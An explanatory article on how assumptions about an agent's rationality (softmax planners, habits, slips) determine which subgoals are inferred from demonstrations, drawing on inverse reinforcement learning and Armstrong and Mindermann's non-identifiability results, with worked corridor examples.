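# How assumptions about rationality decide which subgoals are inferred from behaviour

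## What does it mean to infer subgoals from behaviour?

Subgoal inference means trying to work out, from a record of someone's actions, which intermediate aims that person had on the way to a final goal. Researchers call the record a demonstration, even if the person didn't mean to show anyone anything. It lists the states the person passed through and the actions they took. Engineers want such inferences so that robots and software can learn tasks from examples, and psychologists study them because people constantly read each other's purposes from very little evidence. Economists have a closely related problem, estimating what people want from the choices they make over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the economists' methods with those of machine learning and found that the two fields had independently arrived at much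 the same equations.

Almost everything people do takes several steps. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) give the example of checking email, which involves moving fingers, choosing between mouse and keyboard, and finding the right program among those already open. An assistant who knows how a colleague's task breaks down can recognise sooner what the colleague is doing and help. But the assistant sees only movements. To infer aims from them, the assistant has to assume something about how the colleague pursues those aims, such as how carefully they plan, how often they make mistakes and what habits they have. Under different assumptions, the same movements can suggest different aims.

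### A detour in a corridor

A corridor has nine alcoves along its sides and an exit at the far end. A person walks partway down it, steps into one of the alcoves, comes out and walks on to the exit.

The alcove may have been a subgoal, a place the person meant to reach before leaving, perhaps to pick up a coat. The step may instead have been a random slip, made while thinking about something else. It could also have had a more systematic cause, such as a habit of turning in there from when the alcove held their mail, or a false belief that it led to the way out. Someone who mistook the alcove for the exit was only trying to leave, but someone who wrongly thought their coat was there still meant to reach the alcove, so it was a subgoal even though they were mistaken about what it held.

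Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a similar scene. A woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. (A change of mind would fit the corridor too, if the person set out for the alcove and then thought better of it.)

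The right way to help depends on which explanation is correct. If the person went into the alcove for a coat, a helper could fetch it next time and save them the detour. If they went in by mistake, they don't need anything from the alcove, and bringing them its contents would be a nuisance. If they thought the alcove was the exit, a sign on the wall would help.

Nakahashi and colleagues simulated the fetching case. A worker collects items from a warehouse that holds nine of them and takes them to a destination. A helper uses the worker's path so far, together with earlier paths, to compute the probability that each item is on the worker's list. The helper fetches an item only when its probability passes a threshold, and otherwise stays put. Very young children do something comparable. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) cites evidence that 18-month-old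 infants offer help to adults whose plans they have just seen fail, which means recognising an aim the adult did not achieve.

### States, actions and values

Most of this research describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone making one choice after another. A state, s ∈ S, is whatever about the situation bears on the next choice. In the corridor, the state is where the person is standing. An action, a ∈ A, is something the person can do there, such as stepping forward or into an alcove. The transition probability, p(s′|s,a), is the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A step forward on a dry floor leads to the next square with probability 1, but on ice the probability might be lower.

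The reward, r(s,a), is a number for how good or bad it is, from the person's own point of view, to take action a in state s. In Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse, the reward was −2 for every action and 100 at the destination once the worker had achieved all the subgoals. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in every state. It describes behaviour completely, including in states where nobody has yet seen the person.

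The action value, written Q, measures what an action is worth once its consequences are counted in:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and V(s′) is the Q of the best action available there. So Q is the immediate reward plus the future reward the person can expect if they choose the best actions from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Stepping into an empty alcove has a lower Q than walking on, because the steps in and out reduce the person's total reward and the alcove adds nothing to it.

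When the reward is known, the best policy can be found by planning or by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from demonstrations and looks for the reward function that best explains them, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it. However, many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to the most extreme one, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one.

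In this vocabulary, a subgoal is a state with a reward attached. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, use the simplest version, in which the subgoal state g has a positive constant reward and all other states have none. Q(s,a|g) is then the value of taking action a in state s for someone heading for g. Only the discount factor γ makes it better to reach g sooner. Nakahashi and colleagues instead leave out discounting and penalise each step. In both versions, a person with a coat to collect acts on the values for the alcove until they reach it, and then on the values for the exit.

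### From goals to actions

The planner turns a person's values into the steps they take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R) = π. R contains everything the person wants, and p contains all their rationality, irrationality and biases.

A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest Q-value. Real people take shortcuts, which can be modelled as options, ready-made courses of action that a person chooses as a single step. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes an option by a policy to follow, the states in which it may start, and the probability of stopping in each state along the way. Its everyday example is someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking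 a taxi, because both have worked before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Unlike a subgoal, which is part of what a person wants, an option is part of how they plan. The two are easy to confuse because an option that ends at a given location and a subgoal at that location can produce the same path.

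The most common assumption about the planner is much simpler than this. It is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a|g))

To get the probability of an action, multiply its value by β, take the exponential, and divide by the sum of the same quantity over all the actions available. The number β is the rationality parameter. Near zero it makes all actions about equally likely, whatever they are worth, and the person might as well be tossing coins. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. Only differences in value matter: if one action is worth 1 more than another, the odds in its favour are exp(β), which comes to about 1.1 to 1 at β = 0.1, about 7 to 1 at β = 2 and about 400 to 1 at β = 6. It follows that β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so a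 β of 2 in one experiment and a β of 2 in another need not describe equally careful people. (Notation differs as well. Some authors write α for β, while Rawat and Rust use σ for its inverse and keep β for the discount factor.)

The rule makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which is an attractive feature. It also treats each choice as a fresh random draw, connected to earlier choices only through the state they led to. This suits occasional slips better than habits. If someone makes the same wrong turn every morning, the rule treats each turn as a separate, improbable error, so an observer using it will soon find it more plausible that the person likes what lies at the end of the turn. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn of the reverse error: if a bias keeps someone from ever choosing what they prefer, an observer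 whose model includes only random noise will tend to infer that they do not prefer it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the general point that noise cannot represent all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice. A small change to the formula can account for false beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the softmax form but has the agent act on the state it believes itself to be in, so that an observer can infer its beliefs and goal together.

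The randomness in the rule can be interpreted in more than one way. In much of machine learning, it represents imperfect choice. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose perfectly, but on considerations that the observer cannot see, and standard assumptions about those considerations lead to the same formula. On this interpretation, the person stepped into the alcove for some passing reason missing from the data, not by mistake.

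With a planner in hand, Bayes' rule turns the problem around:

P(g|actions) ∝ P(actions|g) P(g)

The prior, P(g), is how plausible each goal was before anyone moved. A stop at one of the alcoves is quite plausible in advance if they hold lockers, but not if they are bare niches. The likelihood, P(actions|g), is how probable the observed walk would be for someone with that goal. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives the posterior, which is how plausible each goal is given the walk. This procedure is called inverse planning when the likelihood comes from a model of planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes it from inverse reinforcement learning on roughly these grounds: inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a planner,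 possibly a limited one, and infers the intention from it.

The assumed planner is part of the likelihood, so it can change which explanation we infer. The simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested gives the agent one fixed goal and no subgoals. Under this model, a low β is the only explanation for a detour, so the woman on the street appears erratic. Another of their models adds a prior probability of subgoals, which makes an errand a possible explanation too.

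Knowing a person's habits can also change which goal an observer infers. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person whose grocery store is northeast of home and whose workplace is southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, but the person always takes the one that starts north through a park. One morning they set off east. An observer who assumes only that the person plans efficiently cannot tell whether they are going to the store or to work, since heading east is an equally good start towards either, but an observer who knows about the park habit will guess that they are going to work.

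### Predicting and attributing

An observer can predict someone's next action very well and still be wrong about their goals. Baker and colleagues separate the two tasks mathematically, defining goal attribution as the posterior over goals and action prediction as the average probability of the next action across goals, weighted by that posterior. Different goals that lead to the same next action all contribute to the same prediction, so a correct prediction need not favour any one of them.

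A model can also predict behaviour without inferring goals. If the person in the corridor has turned into the same alcove every day for a year, a tally of past steps is enough to forecast tomorrow's walk. Learning a policy directly from demonstrations in this way is called imitation learning, and it may be enough for copying a task. Evans and colleagues illustrate its limits with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still miss what this person values. Rawat and Rust give a formal counterpart, in which the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true one.

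The gap also matters for prediction once circumstances change. Suppose someone moves the coat to a different alcove and tells the person so. If the old alcove was a subgoal because of the coat, the person will now go to the new one. If they went there out of habit, they may well still turn in at the old one. The tally fitted the year's walks without error, but it can't show which forecast is right. Economists face the same problem on a larger scale. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years. Rawat and Rust use this case to explain why a summary of past purchases is a poor guide to the effect of a much lower tax. Predicting that effect requires an estimate of what car buyers want.

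Such an estimate always depends on assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of someone's policy does not determine which combination of planner and reward produced it. In the corridor example, the walk alone does not rule out the coat, the slip, the old habit or the mistaken exit. Which assumptions about the planner would favour one of these explanations, and what could justify those assumptions?

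## Can a planner and a subgoal structure be traded against each other?

A planner and a subgoal structure can be traded against each other almost without limit if the observer is willing to consider any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this for the flat case, in which a person has one reward function and no subgoals. Their argument extends to subgoals in a few steps, and the extension produces explanations that are much harder to dismiss than those in the original proof.

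### The flat case

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in states they have never been in, so watching for longer would add nothing. The policy picks one definite action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p and a reward function R together explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.

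Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the function that returns π whatever reward it receives. They call this the indifferent planner. With this planner, someone who wants the coat in the alcove, someone who can't stand the coat and someone who would like to stay in the corridor forever all take the same walk. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

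The same point has a Bayesian form:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

The sum runs over planners, and P(p) is the prior probability of each planner. The left-hand side cannot be computed without P(p), so anyone who writes down a likelihood for a goal has already chosen P(p), usually by giving a single planner all the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

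Observers of perfectly rational agents face milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the agent's order of preference stays the same. Two reward functions may also make the same behaviour optimal in one corridor but different behaviour optimal in another building, so an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent in both. This does not work when the planner is unknown, because new buildings only add more states to the policy, and the indifferent planner copies the behaviour there too.

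Armstrong and Mindermann list three explanations that fit any policy:

- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and walks anyway.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for every other. The person wants each step for its own sake.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for every other. The person hates every step and always does what they hate most.

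All three are degenerate, because in each of them either the planner or the reward is a copy of the behaviour. They also don't help identify mistakes, because someone who wants nothing can't make one, someone who wants every step they take never makes one, and someone with the anti-greedy planner makes one at every step.

Regret is the usual measure of the damage a helper may do by acting on the wrong reward function. It is how much less the person gets from the helper's policy than from the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which deals with a robot whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. In one example, a household robot registers high reward for standing in the shower and can't tell whether the shower is good or its reward signal is faulty.

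The proof pairs each reward function R that fits the behaviour with −R, which also fits it under a different planner. The value of the helper's policy under −R is the negative of its value under R, so the two values cancel when the regrets under R and −R are added. The sum is the gap between the best and worst values that any policy could achieve under R. The helper can't change that sum, so at least one of the two regrets is half of it or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap shows that, for every policy the helper might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

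Suppose a helper can bring the person the contents of the alcove, take them away for good, or do nothing. These actions are worth 1, −1 and 0 respectively if the person wants the contents, and −1, 1 and 0 if the person wants to be rid of them. The worst possible regret is 2. Doing nothing has a regret of 1 in either case, which is half the maximum, and no choice guarantees less. This is a worst-case bound, and a helper with grounds for thinking that people who walk into the alcove rarely want to be rid of its contents can expect to do far better, but those grounds have to come from something other than the policy.

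### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its input and recites a long list of moves, even though such a planner seems complicated enough that it should. Results of this kind usually matter much less once the observer prefers simple hypotheses.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The simplest explanation of a policy π is some pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward. A program that contains p and R can run p on R to obtain π. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate explanation, for instance by pairing a planner that returns π for any input with a reward of zero. So each degenerate explanation is at most c bits longer than the simplest explanation, where c is the length of those extra lines (their Proposition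 7).

Proposition 8 concerns negating both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R produce the policy π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Flipping two signs takes very little code, so every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants exactly the opposite.

Opposite reward functions can explain the same behaviour without a planner as absurd-sounding as the flipped one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens, and he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward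 functions are exact opposites, and Alice acts sensibly under either.

Both propositions depend on the programming language, because program length does. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation has the code "0" and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, one in which the basic operations (running a planner on a reward, flipping a sign, turning a policy into a planner) all take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

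The size of c also matters, because under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If c is 2 bits, a degenerate explanation has at least a quarter of the probability of the simplest one, but if c is 10 bits, the guaranteed minimum is only about a thousandth. So the proofs establish that simplicity can't count heavily against the degenerate explanations, but not that it favours them.

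For that, Armstrong and Mindermann also need their conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. Their main argument is that a reasonable explanation contains a lot of information about error, because it implies, for every state, how far the person's choice falls short of what they want. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for various goods. To describe that bias properly, an explanation has to specify how strong it is, for whom, and why it affects chocolate more than wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If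 the right explanation depends on such judgements, it contains information that the policy lacks. Finally, thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method for inferring wants from behaviour.

The weak point is the comparison, because a reasonable explanation can be complex without being more complex than its rivals. Every explanation of a human policy has to generate something enormously complicated. If human behaviour really does come from something like goals and a planning process, the shortest program for the behaviour may well include them, and the degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer. A similar argument could be made in physics, where one could describe the universe by an empty starting point and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. Armstrong and Mindermann's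 reasoning about error is a partial answer, since a program that outputs both the behaviour and the errors must be longer than one that outputs the behaviour alone, unless there is a short way to compute the errors from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence that none exists. Proposition 8 doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because even if the right explanation is the simplest, its mirror image is only slightly more complex.

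The obvious fixes don't work either. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy it copies. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but one could then use the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner in the other half, dividing the complexity between planner and reward as required.

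### Replacing the reward with subgoals

Nobody seems to have published a version of the theorem for subgoals, and the nearest published results fix the planner in advance. The argument below therefore extends Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and is not an established theorem, though each step is short enough to check.

Let G be a subgoal structure, such as "the fourth alcove, then the exit", and let h be a planner that turns subgoal structures into policies. The pair explains the behaviour π if h(G) = π. The person in the corridor passes the square outside the alcove twice, turning in the first time and walking on the second. A policy that depends only on position can't prescribe both, so for now let the state include a record of where the person has already been. The two choices then belong to different states.

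The theorem applies directly to subgoal structures. If the planner h returns π for every structure it receives, the same walk is compatible with a subgoal in the fourth alcove, in the seventh, in all nine or in none. As before, the probability of the walk given a structure is undefined until someone specifies how plausible each planner is.

The greedy planner also has a counterpart when each action leads to one definite next state. Let the subgoal in every state be the state that π leads to next, and let the planner look one step ahead and take an action that gets there. This reproduces the whole path, though the planner may choose a different action from the person's when both lead to the same state. The walk down the corridor then has a separate subgoal for each floor tile. Šošić and colleagues note in a footnote that, with a separate subgoal for each state, their model can reproduce any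 rule of action that is optimal for some reward function. They offer this, without a rigorous proof, as a sign of how much behaviour the model can cover. The same flexibility means that a perfect fit is no evidence that the subgoals are real.

The restriction to deterministic moves is necessary. Suppose a person stands on an icy square where "left" and "right" each work 90 per cent of the time, "stay" always works, and "shuffle" moves them left or right with a probability of 40 per cent each and otherwise leaves them where they are. For each of the three squares, some other action is more likely than shuffling to get them there, so the planner that ignores its input can explain the shuffle but an optimal one-step planner with a single target square can't.

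Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy planner doesn't transfer as directly to subgoal structures. Its counterpart would need places the person wants to avoid, and a structure that contains only places to reach has none.

### Moving waypoints into the planner

So far the alternatives have been silly. A more troubling one starts from an entirely sensible explanation. Suppose that h is a near-optimal planner, which takes short routes and rarely errs, and that G is "the fourth alcove, then the exit". Now define a second planner, h′, which receives only a final goal and always calls at the fourth alcove on the way to it:

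h′(exit) = h(fourth alcove, exit) = π

The person described by h′ wants only to leave and goes to the alcove out of habit. h′ therefore places the alcove in the planner instead of among the person's goals. Cundy and Filan put hierarchy into the planner in much the same way, using options, which are ready-made courses of action.

Neither part of this explanation copies the behaviour. The planner h′ responds to its goal. If the person wanted to leave by a different door, it would take them to the alcove and then to that door. People do have habits like this. The construction works for each waypoint separately, so any subset can stay in the structure while the rest become habits. The route of a warehouse worker who stops at four shelves before the loading bay therefore has 2⁴ = 16 such explanations, ranging from one where all four stops are subgoals to one where all four are habits.

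Whether the visit is a habit or a subgoal matters a great deal to a helper. Suppose every action in the corridor has a reward of −2, and reaching the exit has a reward of 100 if the person has achieved all their subgoals. Stepping into the alcove and out again takes two actions, which lowers the person's total reward by 4. A helper who locks the alcove raises that total by 4 per walk if the visit is only a habit, but prevents the person from getting the 100 if the alcove is a subgoal.

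Simplicity doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, because both contain a near-optimal planner, a final goal and the location of the fourth alcove, and they differ only in where they record that location. The answer here therefore depends on the observer's prior, which will favour the habit if it penalises only subgoals and the subgoal if it penalises only habits.

Moving the coat to another alcove, and telling the person, is a real test, but it doesn't settle whether the person wants the coat or acts from habit. If the person follows the coat, that refutes a habit of turning in at the fourth alcove, but not a habit of going wherever the coat is. The full policy already contains the person's response to every such experiment, and for any response there is a habit to match. As the experiments accumulate, the matching habits become more like wanting the coat, and at some point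 most people would say that a "habit" of tracking a coat around a building is just a desire for the coat. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what the word "wanting" should cover, which can't be derived from the movements alone.

The mirror-image argument has a more natural form here as well. Take any reversible relabelling σ of subgoal structures, and let the new planner undo the relabelling before it plans. Then the relabelled structure with the new planner produces the same behaviour as the old pair did:

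h″(σ(G)) = h(σ⁻¹(σ(G))) = h(G) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's sign flip is the special case in which σ negates every reward. In the corridor, σ might shift each alcove along by one, with the ninth becoming the first. The person then means to leave a note in the fifth alcove, miscounts, and leaves it in the fourth. If nobody mentions the missing notes, the mistake may recur every day. This explanation is hardly longer than the original in any language that can express "the next one along" briefly.

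### Subgoals the observer cannot see

This assumed that the state contains a record of the person's movements so far. The more usual description includes only their position, and the observer can't see their current subgoal. Adding the subgoal to the state makes the problem flat again. The enlarged state is (s, u), where s is the position and u is the stage of the task, such as "coat not yet collected" or "coat collected". The person then needs only one reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies unchanged. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy completely, whereas here the policy depends on u and the observer sees only s.

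Suppose an observer finds that the person, on the square outside the alcove, turns in half the time and walks on half the time. This fits both someone with two stages, who turns in before the visit and walks on after it, and someone with no stages, who tosses a coin each time they reach the square. The observer can distinguish the two by the order of events. The coin-tosser makes exactly one visit on a quarter of their walks (heads, then tails), so the chance of them making exactly one visit on each of ten walks in a row is about one in a million.

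The order of events shows that something inside the person changes during the visit, but not what changes. They may now have the coat, or they may now have done what they always do. Both changes happen at the same moment and have the same effect on where the person goes next. Some subgoals do not affect even the order of events. If the person means to glance at a noticeboard they would pass anyway, their path is the same as if they had no such aim.

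The hidden considerations in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey are drawn anew at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the visible state. They therefore can't carry over from one step to the next the way a subgoal does until the person reaches it.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) is the closest published analysis. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task. Events such as entering a certain room move the agent between stages, and the reward for an event depends on the stage. The observer sees the agent's position and the events, but not the rewards or the stage. The planner is fixed and known. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, which leads to a form of the softmax rule.

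Since the stage is hidden, Shehab and colleagues describe behaviour by the probability of each action given the agent's position and the history of events. Two machines that produce the same probabilities for every history are "policy-equivalent", so no amount of observation can tell them apart. The main theorem is that an observer who knows these probabilities for long enough histories can always recover a machine policy-equivalent to the true one. A sufficient length is the number of positions times the square of the largest number of stages the machine might have.

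In the first example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 squares. The formula gives a length of 256 events for four stages, but six events were enough. The algorithm found six machines, all of which were the true one with its stages renamed, which is the best possible result.

In a contrasting example, a robot has to stack blocks in one configuration and then another while avoiding a third. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random and an observer can't tell success from failure. With up to four stages allowed, the algorithm found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. With a limit of three, it found only one, apart from renamed versions. The true machine has four stages, so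 preferring the smallest machine removed the ambiguity but ruled out the correct answer.

Shehab and colleagues' observer already knew how the robot plans. An observer who doesn't know that faces two problems at once, because many combinations of stages and actions match the visible behaviour and each combination has many explanations. This is harder than the flat case, where the observer knew the policy and only had to explain it, because hidden subgoals leave part of the policy unknown.

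### Ruling out planners

The natural reply is that nobody entertains arbitrary planners, since a function that produces the same walk whatever the person wants isn't planning in any ordinary sense. This is a good reply, and two modest requirements are enough to act on it. Behaviour should change when the goal changes, which excludes the planner that ignores its input. A subgoal structure should also be shorter than the list of steps it explains, which excludes the string of tiny errands. Many methods build in something like the second requirement. Šošić and colleagues' prior, for instance, makes nearby states likely to share a subgoal.

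But the person with a habit meets both requirements, and so does the person who miscounts. To exclude them, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as that people always take a shortest route from one subgoal to the next and never make mistakes. An alcove is a dead end, so no shortest route between two other places passes through it. Under this assumption, anyone who enters the fourth alcove must have had a subgoal inside, and one walk is enough to prove it. A subgoal at the noticeboard remains undetectable. Nakahashi and colleagues use a weaker version of this assumption. In their model, people head fairly efficiently for their current subgoal, so behaviour that makes little sense for any single subgoal is strong evidence that one has ended and another has begun.

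More elaborate restrictions can also be enough. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator follows a hierarchical policy built from options, with a known mathematical form but unknown parameters. The algorithm sees only states and actions, never which option is active, so it alternates between estimating the active options and re-estimating the parameters. If the demonstrator has such a policy and some technical conditions hold, the algorithm ends up close to the true parameters with high probability. This guarantee doesn't establish whether an option reflects something the person wants or is just a way of getting around.

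*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains about flat rewards under three standard assumptions: that people choose optimally, follow the softmax rule, or maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Under each assumption, behaviour narrows down the reward considerably but doesn't determine it completely. The problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore comes from trying to learn the planner and the reward together from one stream of behaviour, guided only by simplicity, and not from behaviour being uninformative.

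The difficulty is then finding a restriction that is true, and Skalse and Abate don't think any available one is. They point out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, and they expect every practical model to be wrong to some degree. The shortest-route assumption is certainly wrong about people, because they have habits and miscount doors. Loosening it to allow for habits makes it more accurate, but the rival explanations then fit the behaviour again.

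Data can partly justify restricting the class of planners. The set of all planners can fit any behaviour, but a restricted class can fail. If the observer assumes that people have a single goal and never err, one visit to an alcove on the way to the exit proves the assumption wrong. Evidence about memory, attention or reaction times can also make some planners implausible before the observer sees anyone walk the corridor. But when two classes of planner both fit everything a person does or would do, no observation of behaviour can distinguish them.

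Inferring wants from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a belief that observation alone can't supply about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because we often agree about each other's wants and mistakes even though the theorem applies to us as much as to any machine. This agreement is good evidence that the assumptions exist but weaker evidence that they are correct, since people who share a blind spot will also agree. The cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann cite suggest that people share the assumptions only in part.

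In most methods, the formula for the planner determines the choice, which is rarely described as a normative assumption. The softmax rule is a typical case. An observer who combines it with a list of possible subgoals allows for waypoints the agent wants and for random slips, but not for habits. The observer must then interpret the visit to the alcove as either a wanted waypoint or a slip, depending on how improbable they take a slip to be.

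## When does a detour count as a subgoal rather than a mistake?

When the only possible explanations for a detour are a subgoal and a random slip, the softmax rule lets us choose between them by calculation, and the corridor is small enough to do this by hand.

### A single visit

Suppose each of the nine alcoves opens off its own square of floor. On every square, the person either steps forward or steps into the alcove. As before, each step costs 2, so a needless visit costs 4. For someone who wants only to leave, entering the fourth alcove is therefore worth 4 less than walking on. For someone with a subgoal there, walking on is worth 4 less than entering, because they would go one step too far and have to take one step back. The softmax rule then gives:

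P(enter | subgoal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4β))

P(enter | no subgoal) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β))

The first probability is exp(4β) times the second. Every other choice on the walk is equally probable under both explanations, so one visit multiplies the odds in favour of a subgoal by exp(4β). Suppose the observer's odds beforehand were 1 to 20 against the fourth alcove being a subgoal. The odds afterwards depend on β:

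| β | Chance of slipping into a given alcove | Factor from one visit | Odds of subgoal to slip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 55 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.03% | about 3,000 | about 150 |
| 6 | 4 in 100 billion | 26 billion | 1.3 billion |

The inference switches from mistake to subgoal when β rises above ln(20)/4, or about 0.75. Someone with that β enters any given alcove by mistake about once in 21 passes, and enters at least one of the nine by mistake on roughly 35 per cent of walks. An observer who sets β lower assumes the person is very absent-minded. Nakahashi and colleagues used β = 6, with the same penalty per step, to model people's judgements about the warehouse. At that value, a single detour is almost proof of a subgoal.

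The same reasoning works for any goal and any set of observed actions. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) compare the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If including the actions adds Δ to the cost, the odds of seeing them are exp(−βΔ). For someone who wants only the exit, Δ is 4. For someone with a subgoal in the alcove, every successful plan includes the visit, so the formula makes the visit certain. The factor favouring the subgoal becomes 1 + exp(4β), and the observer's conclusion changes at β = 0.74 instead of 0.75, so the choice of formula hardly affects the answer.

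Their main example shows why an observer would want to allow for slips. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid to one of six possible goals, by a route that isn't the shortest to any of them. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method, which assumed perfect planning, would have rejected all six goals, including the one the agent reached. With the softer rule, three goals lead for the first three steps, two lead after step 7, and only the right one is left after step 11. None of the candidates includes a stop along the way. If the observer allowed for stops, a stop could also explain the agent's wandering, and the choice between slips and a stop would again depend on β.

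### Letting the walk choose β

An observer who doesn't want to pick β in advance can use whichever value makes the walk most probable. The walk contains ten choices, nine of them forward and one into the alcove. Stepping out again isn't a choice because it is the only move available there. Let q = 1/(1 + exp(−4β)) be the probability of choosing the better option. If the visit was a slip, the person chose well nine times and badly once, so the probability of the walk is q⁹(1 − q). This reaches its maximum of 0.039 at q = 0.9, where β is about 0.55. If the alcove was a subgoal, the person chose well all ten times, so the probability is q¹⁰, which approaches 1 as β grows.

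Fitting β separately for each explanation therefore favours the subgoal by a factor of 1/0.039, or about 26. The odds go from 20 to 1 against the subgoal to about 1.3 to 1 in its favour. A second identical walk multiplies the odds by 26 again, to about 33 to 1.

This procedure somewhat favours the subgoal, because it concludes from ten good choices that the person never makes a bad one. A more cautious observer could average over β, for instance by treating every value of q between one half and 1 as equally likely. The factor is then about 10 for one walk and 190 for two, which gives odds of 0.5 and 9.5 in favour of the subgoal. After one walk, this observer would still think a mistake more likely, unlike an observer using the first procedure, but after two walks both would favour the subgoal.

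Daily detours into the alcove can't be explained as mistakes, because no single value of the rationality parameter β makes a person both careless enough to enter by accident and consistent enough to do it every day.

People often repeat the same mistake, though. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who has three walking routes to work and takes the same needlessly long one four days in a row. An observer who knows the person only wants to get to the office, and who uses the softmax rule, still confidently predicts the shortest route for the fifth day, because under that rule each day's error is independent of earlier ones.

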